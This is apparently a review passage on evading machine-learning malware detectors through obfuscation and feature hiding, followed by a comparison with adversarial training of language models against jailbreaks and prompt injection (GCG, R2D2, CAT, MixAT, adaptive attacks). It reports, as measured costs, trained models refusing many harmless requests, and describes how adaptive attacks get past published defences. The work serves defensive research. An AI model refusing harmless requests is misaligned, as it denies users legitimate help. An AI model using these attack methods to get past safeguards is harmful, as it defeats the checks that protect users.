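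Obfuscation changes a program's code to make it harder to analyse without changing what the program does. Developers of legitimate apps use it to protect their code from copying. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, and Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025), in *Light up that Droid!*, describe how the main techniques affect Android features:

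| Technique | What it does | Effect on static features |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Replaces the developer's own names with meaningless ones | Some component names change, but system functions keep theirs |
| String encryption | Stores text in encrypted form until the app needs it | Network addresses disappear |
| Reflection | Looks up a function by name at run time instead of calling it directly | Direct calls disappear, but the name may remain as text |
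| Class encryption | Encrypts whole units of code | Many function calls disappear, but the manifest stays readable |
| Packing or loading code at run time | Keeps the real code compressed, encrypted or outside the file until the app runs | Little of the original code is left to inspect |

The effect of reflection depends on how the detector extracts its features. Demontis and colleagues expected reflection to have little effect on Drebin, because the names of system functions stay in the file. An extractor that looks only for direct calls would miss calls made through reflection, and searching for the names also fails if the malware encrypts them.

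### Features that are hard to hide

An Android app can use a protected function only if it requests the right permission in its manifest. Demontis and colleagues therefore rule out removing permissions and, for a similar reason, intent filters. Malware can rename some components, but the ones that Android uses to start the app have to stay recognisable.

These features are also among the easiest to add. Dillon trained networks on malware with features added from benign apps. The training stopped the vast majority of these attacks when they added function calls, but it was less successful when they added intents or permissions.

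Restricting a detector to manifest features also lowers its accuracy. When Demontis and colleagues did this with Sec-SVM, their linear detector with evenly spread weights, it caught significantly less unaltered malware.

### How much obfuscation changes features and verdicts

Demontis and colleagues ran DexGuard, a commercial obfuscator, on about 1,500 malicious apps. Using four techniques and three combinations of them, they produced about 10,500 altered apps. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate never fell below 90%. Class encryption harmed detection most because it hid many function calls, but it left the manifest features intact.

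Molina-Coronado and colleagues used three open-source obfuscators on apps from AndroZoo. For each type of feature, they trained a random forest on unobfuscated apps and compared its verdicts before and after obfuscation. The table gives the overlap in features and verdicts between the original and obfuscated versions, where 100% means no change. For each type, the combination of tool and technique that produced the lowest feature overlap also produced the lowest verdict overlap.

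| Feature type | Average feature overlap | Lowest feature overlap | Average verdict overlap | Lowest verdict overlap | Most harmful technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 97.7% | 79.9% | 96.8% | 67.4% | Reflection |
| Components | 93.9% | 21.9% | 96.1% | 50.6% | Renaming |
| Function calls | 75.1% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 30.5% | Reflection |
| Strings | 83.3% | 0.9% | 87.4% | 7.8% | Encryption |

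The overlap is the number of features in both versions divided by the number in at least one, so additions lower it as well as removals. An app that kept all 50 of its features and gained 50 more would have an overlap of 50%. These figures therefore don't measure the share of features that disappeared. Some techniques mainly added features, for example by inserting intermediate functions.

A detector's verdicts depend more on which features change than on how many. Reflection with one tool, AAMO, left an overlap of 48.7% in function calls and 99.8% in verdicts. With another, DroidChameleon, the overlap in function calls was slightly lower, at 40.7%, but the overlap in verdicts fell to 30.5%. DroidChameleon hides many more system calls because it makes fewer checks before changing a call.

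Complete detectors lost less, because they combine several types of feature:

| Detector | Malware caught, original | Malware caught, obfuscated | Benign apps flagged, original | Benign apps flagged, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls only | 92.8% | 85.8% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| Drebin | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Permissions, function calls and strings | 92.0% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |

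All three also flagged fewer benign apps after obfuscation, so part of the drop in detection may be because obfuscation lowers the scores of all apps. Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested techniques one at a time and left out packing. Malware that combined techniques could hide much more.

Other studies of Android detectors also found losses. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), Molina-Coronado and colleagues report that all eight detectors performed worse on obfuscated malware. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) links the size of the loss to the choice of features. Performance changed little for detectors that checked for selected function calls, while those that relied on code structure were more vulnerable. In *BINCTX*, Liu, Yang and Xiao (2025) combined manifest features with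 an image of the app's code and counts of library use. Their detector's F1 score was 94.7% overall and 84% after commercial obfuscation.

The evidence for Windows import features is less direct. In *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019), rewriting 3,000 program files without changing their behaviour altered their static features and made a simple statistical detector less accurate. Molina-Coronado and colleagues also describe 2020 work by Aghakhani and colleagues, who found that static features carried too little information for machine-learning detectors to classify packed Windows programs reliably. Neither result isolates the effect of functions that a program looks up at run time. Researchers could measure that effect by comparing each program's import list with the functions it calls in a sandbox.

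### Additions have side effects

An attack on a feature vector can switch on any absent feature separately, but an attack on a program has to produce something that works. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give four constraints on such attacks:

- **Available changes.** The attacker needs a way to make each change automatically.
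- **Preserved behaviour.** The altered malware must still do what the original did.
- **Plausibility.** The result must look like a real program to someone who inspects it.
- **Resistance to preprocessing.** The changes must survive clean-up steps such as deleting unused code.

To satisfy them, the attacker may have to add more than planned. A call to a function needs valid inputs, for example, and the code that prepares those inputs can have features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original vector and δ the intended change, the detector receives

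x + δ + η,

where η contains the side effects. They can raise or lower the malware score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance.

In the five-feature Android detector from the first section, adding a widget and a wallpaper permission lowered a malicious app's score from 2.0 to 0.4, below the threshold of 1.0. Suppose the widget's code also adds a location request, which has a weight of +0.7. The score is then 1.1, and the detector catches the app.

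Some combinations of features can't occur. For example, Drebin can't record a permission as used unless the app contains a call that uses it. A defender can strip unused permissions and, as Demontis and colleagues suggest, ignore functions that the app can never reach. The attacker would then have to insert code that runs, which is more likely to break the malware.

These constraints make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working code from benign apps into malware, together with the code it depended on. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, taking only minutes on average to alter each app. Herzog and colleagues, who call this attack APG, report that it produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four original test configurations.

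Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real programs can succeed only if an attack on feature vectors succeeds under the corresponding constraints. A defender could use this result to rule out real attacks, but only if the constraints cover everything the attacker can do. A proof limited to adding features doesn't rule out attacks that hide features.

### The allowed set when some 1s can become 0s

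To include hiding, let H be the set of features that an attacker can hide. With unlimited additions, the enlarged allowed set is

S₂(x) = { x̄ : x̄ᵢ = 1 for every feature i that x has and that is not in H }.

For example, let x be [1,1,0], where the attacker can hide only the second feature. Addition-only attacks can reach [1,1,0] and [1,1,1]. The enlarged set also contains [1,0,0] and [1,0,1]. In general, the enlarged set has 2^(a + h) vectors, where a is the number of absent features and h is the number of present features that the attacker can hide.

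An attacker can hide few features compared with the hundreds of thousands of absent Drebin features they could add, but hiding can matter most because it removes evidence of malice. In the linear example from the section on monotone detectors, the malware scored 0.5 after the defender raised the bias, and no addition could get it past the detector. If the attacker hides the second feature, which has a weight of 1, the score falls to −0.5 and the malware passes. Its feature vector is then identical to benign program A's, so no detector using these features could catch the malware without also flagging program A.

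The monotone guarantee therefore doesn't cover attackers who hide features. Adversarial training has a similar gap if it searches only over added features. The network then never trains on malware with missing evidence, and its adversarial loss can be low even though its loss on [1,0,0] is high.

A defender can replace S(x) with S₂(x) in the min-max objective, but more of the altered malware will then have the same features as benign programs, which makes errors harder to avoid.

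Hiding a feature can also switch on another, which shrinks the set of vectors the attacker can reach. Suppose that hiding the second feature in [1,1,0] always switches on the third, which records the presence of code that decrypts text. The attacker can then reach [1,1,0], [1,1,1] and [1,0,1], but not [1,0,0]. A training search that ignores this side effect prepares the detector for [1,0,0], which no real malware would have.

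### Tests with both additions and removals

Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers who could only add features, and stronger ones who could also remove features from an app's code. The detectors were linear, so an attacker who knew the weights could find the best changes by sorting the features by weight. Such an attacker needed two changes to reduce Drebin's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level.

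The attacker's five most frequent changes were all additions against Drebin but all removals against Sec-SVM. Against Sec-SVM, the attacker most often removed a call, found in 46% of the malware, that identifies the phone's network operator. The researchers had tuned Sec-SVM against simulated attacks of both kinds, and the tuning gave features typical of malware larger weights than features typical of benign apps. Removing malicious features therefore helped the attacker more than adding benign ones.

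The same shift is likely with any detector that resists additions. Adding features never helps an attacker evade a monotone linear detector, so removing them is the only option left. A neural network trained successfully against additions should also give the attacker more reason to hide features, although the experiment by Demontis and colleagues didn't test one.

Later tests that allowed some removals, including those of DeepTrust and of Li and Li's deep ensembles, report detection rates for additions and removals combined, so they don't show how much removal contributed. A direct test would attack the rFGSM-trained or GRAMS-trained Windows network first with additions alone and then with removals also allowed, using the same number of changes and search effort each time.

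### Does hiding give malware away?

Defenders can reply that hiding features takes work and leaves evidence. Demontis and colleagues warn that one mistake in removing a function call can make Android close the app. Hiding a call may also introduce other calls that look more suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation in their own attack partly for this reason.

The obfuscators in the 2025 test were unreliable. Of the 15 combinations of tool and technique that Molina-Coronado and colleagues tried, two produced no usable files, and the others succeeded on 22% to 88% of apps. These rates may be too high, because a rebuilt file may not run correctly. But many of the failures came from faults in the tools, which a determined attacker could fix or avoid.

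Whether the traces help depends on how often benign apps have them too. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, more than 87% of benign apps and 96% of malicious or unwanted apps contained obfuscation. If these rates held for 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malicious, flagging every obfuscated app would catch 960 malicious apps but also flag about 7,830 benign ones. Only about 11% of the flagged apps would be malicious. Obfuscation in general is therefore weak evidence of malice, though particular kinds, such as packing with an unusual tool, may be more informative.

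Detecting obfuscation is a separate problem from deciding whether an app is malicious. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) lists several tools for detecting it, including AndrODet, which learns to recognise obfuscation from an app's code, and DANdroid, which looks for signs such as encrypted classes while classifying malware. Molina-Coronado and colleagues note that other researchers found too little variety in AndrODet's training data. They also warn that a detector may learn to recognise the obfuscator instead of the malware if only the malware in its training set is obfuscated.

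Combining features from different parts of an app is more promising, because hiding one kind may leave the others intact. *DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that over 95% of obfuscation techniques target the file containing an app's compiled code. Its detector uses that file together with permissions, intents and function calls. The paper reports 98.0% accuracy on unaltered apps and over 98% under both obfuscation and adversarial attacks. Since the attacks didn't lower the detector's accuracy, they may have been too weak to test it properly.

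Training on obfuscated malware can also help. Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Bacci and colleagues in which obfuscation weakened a static detector but not one that observed apps while they ran. Bacci and colleagues concluded that adding obfuscated samples to the static detector's training data could easily reduce the problem. An attacker could respond with a different technique, as with retraining on added features. Observing apps while they run avoids much of this problem but takes longer, and some malware behaves differently when it detects a test environment.

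## What does this work suggest about making language models robust?

The malware results suggest that a language model trained against a weak or narrow search will resist that search and remain vulnerable to others. Experiments on language models mostly support this. They also show that the trained models refuse more harmless requests, which is the equivalent of more false alarms. But attackers who edit text are not limited to additions, and there is no known equivalent of a monotone detector for text.

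### How text resembles a binary feature vector

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token by 2%, just as a program can't import 2% of a function. However, the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a trainer can change those numbers by any amount. Adversarial training can therefore search for attacks among real prompts, altered embeddings, or both.

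*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats malware and text as two cases of one problem, because an altered program must still run and an altered text must still be plausible. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) draws on attacks from both fields to harden classifiers that recognise web addresses generated by malware. Both papers study classifiers, so applying the malware results to models that answer requests is reasoning by analogy.

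### Searching tokens and searching embeddings

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used token search, works somewhat like GRAMS, using the gradient to suggest changes and then running the model to see which help. But a binary feature has only one other value, while a token can be replaced by any other in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ ways to fill 20 positions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG typically tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all.

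The gradient is also a poor guide in a search over prompts. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this discrete search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

Searching embeddings takes much less computation than searching text, but the result usually isn't text. Continuous adversarial training trains on the altered embeddings directly, without the rounding used in the gradient-sign methods for malware. It also searches a smaller region than the malware search, which can reach any combination of added features. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) capped each change at between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, so the region may contain no real prompt except the original.

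### R2D2 and training on searched prompts

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of harmful test requests and a training method called R2D2, which uses GCG as its inner search. A full GCG search took about 20 minutes per prompt, too long to repeat at every update, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 altered prompts. At each training step, it improves eight of them with five GCG steps against the current model, then adjusts the model's weights. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. DeepTrust reuses its alterations in a similar way.

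R2D2 minimises

−log(1 − p(harmful)) − log p(refusal) + ordinary loss on helpful conversations.

Here p(harmful) is the probability that the model gives a chosen harmful response, and p(refusal) is the probability that it gives a fixed refusal, both given the altered prompt. If the search raises p(harmful) from 1% to 60%, the first term rises from 0.01 to 0.92. The last term serves the same purpose as the benign programs in the malware objective, since without it the model could learn to refuse everything.

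The search looks for prompts that produce one specific harmful response, but a model can word the same harmful content in many ways. Even a perfect search could therefore miss the most dangerous prompt.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2-trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with ordinary safety training. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues proposed that broad protection may require training on several different attacks, as the malware experiments also suggest.

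The model at first seemed only slightly less helpful. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for a comparable model. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" unless they asked politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. Harmful requests in the training data tend to be blunt commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse blunt commands, whether or not they were harmful.

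### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. In their measurements, one weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568. They call this method CAT and report that it needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure matches CAPO, a variant of CAT, and assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues describe only 500, which would reduce the factor to about 75.

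A model's loss under embedding attacks also had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under GCG. This supports the case that embedding attacks can replace token searches during training. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation across only four models, and the result provides little evidence about attacks that rewrite a whole prompt.

Tests with those attacks have produced conflicting results. In the study by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 40% against R2D2. *MixAT* (2025) reports 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2, using released versions of both models. Each test used only 40 requests, so chance may explain some of the disagreement, but differences this large probably also reflect how the researchers ran the attack or formatted the prompts.

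Latent adversarial training, or LAT, instead perturbs activations, the numbers a model computes in its hidden layers. In MixAT's experiments, LAT was hard to tune on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. One version gave almost no protection, and another resisted attacks better, but its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. A released LAT version of Llama 3 did much better, but MixAT reports that attempts to reproduce it with the public code failed.

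Embedding attacks are still attractive because they are fast. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still argues for using them on the grounds that finding strong jailbreak prompts takes a lot of computation.

### Combining prompts and perturbations

MixAT rewrites a harmful request using a set of persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten prompt, so the search starts from a real attack and explores the region around it. For about half of the training batches, MixAT perturbs the original request instead.

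The table gives results for Zephyr. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of six attacks, or the plain request, succeeded. The refusal rates are calculated from the model's compliance with 250 harmless requests in a test called XSTest.

| Training | Persuasive rewriting | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 1.2% |
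| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, stronger version | 30.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| Rewriting and perturbation, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 52.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 43.6% |

R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, stopped all of them but only about a third of the persuasive rewrites. Training on rewritten prompts protected better against rewrites than against GCG. Many malware detectors trained on one attack gained similarly narrow protection. MixAT protected better against both kinds of attack, at an estimated training cost of about $11, compared with $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG prompts raised MixAT's cost to about $80.

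The closest parallel to retraining a malware detector on a fixed batch of adversarial examples is an experiment in MixAT that generated all the attacks against the original model before training. Compared with updating the attacks during training, this raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Continually updating the attacks therefore seems to matter for language models too. The paper's main table gives 15.0% instead of 12.5% for Zephyr, a difference of one request out of 40.

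MixAT reduces helpfulness more than the results on Zephyr suggest. Llama 3 and two Qwen models trained with MixAT refused between 53% and 60% of the harmless requests, while the undefended versions refused at most 2%. Much of this loss doesn't show up in the paper's other measures of general ability, since scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed.

Differences in how often models refuse harmless requests also complicate comparisons between methods, much as false positive rates do for malware detectors. Adding GCG prompts to MixAT halved the "any attack" rate on Zephyr, a difference of three requests, but the model also refused far more harmless requests. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model refusing more requests overall.

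### What adapted attacks found

None of the attacks in those tests was redesigned around the defence. Nasr and colleagues redesigned attacks around 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success originally reported for most was near zero. The defences covered both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

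Three of the 12 defences trained a model on attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every request under an attack that used reinforcement learning. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injections, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. StruQ, another defence against injections, failed in every case tested.

Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that meaningful robustness has come only from optimising the attack inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. Their evidence comes from image models, and they didn't test R2D2, CAT, LAT or MixAT.

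As in the 2019 malware contest, a min-max objective was not enough by itself to stop attacks. Data Sentinel, a detector fine-tuned with such an objective, was meant to catch inputs that divert a language model from its task. The adapted attack evaded the detector in every case and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

People also remain better than automated searches at finding jailbreaks and prompt injections. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition together succeeded every time. Someone training a malware detector on feature vectors can make the automated search stronger, but the strongest known attacks on language models may come from people, and no one can run a human competition before every weight update.

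More recent models resist most automated attacks but not all. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with thousands of harmful requests. Across two families of attack, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The study doesn't separate adversarial training from the models' other defences, so it can't show how much that training contributed.

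### Where the comparison fails

Someone writing a prompt can delete, replace or reorder words as well as add them, or start again. Mazeika and colleagues therefore distinguish making small changes to an input from searching for jailbreaks, where any input is allowed. They describe training against jailbreaks as restricting what a model may output, rather than making it less sensitive to small changes.

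An attacker who modifies malware has to keep it working. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is preserving its meaning, because the model has to produce what the attacker wants. This constraint is much looser, since the same request can take countless forms, and Rando and colleagues note that an attacker can split it into harmless-looking questions. Some successful prompts contain strings that look like gibberish to a person.

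Attack success is also harder to measure for language models. Researchers can check directly whether a malware detector's verdict changed, even if some of the labels behind it are wrong. But a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model to judge that. The judge built for HarmBench matched human labels 93% of the time, while four of the five earlier judges it was compared with matched them between 64% and 75% of the time. The choice of judge can also change which model looks safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of seven models depended on how it measured success.

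No known ordering of prompts would support a monotone defence. Adding words to a prompt can make a harmless request harmful, or turn a harmful one into a question about prevention. A filter whose threat score could only rise as words were added would flag a news report for quoting a single threat. An attacker could still evade it by rewording the threat.

Language models may be easier to defend than malware detectors in one respect. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt. A defender can then check the answer as well as the request, while a static malware detector has only the file. They reply that harmful knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define, let alone to verify that a model will never provide it.

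### How to test the analogy

Researchers could test whether the malware results carry over to language models by training copies of the same model against searches of different strength, then attacking each copy with methods adapted to it. They would compare the copies at the same rate of wrongful refusal, which they might match by scaling the small set of extra weights that MixAT trains, since larger scales made the model both harder to attack and more likely to refuse. If the results carry over, copies trained against stronger searches should resist unfamiliar attacks better, while copies trained against weak ones should look safe only under the attack used in their training.

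Another test would use a problem small enough to solve exactly. Rando and colleagues mention restricted problems, such as jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length. If an attacker could add two tokens from a list of 1,000, each request would have a million possible prefixes, and researchers could check them all. They could see how often the training search missed a successful attack and whether those misses predicted later failures. The result would apply only to the restricted problem, but it would let researchers study weak search separately from the harder question of what counts as harm.
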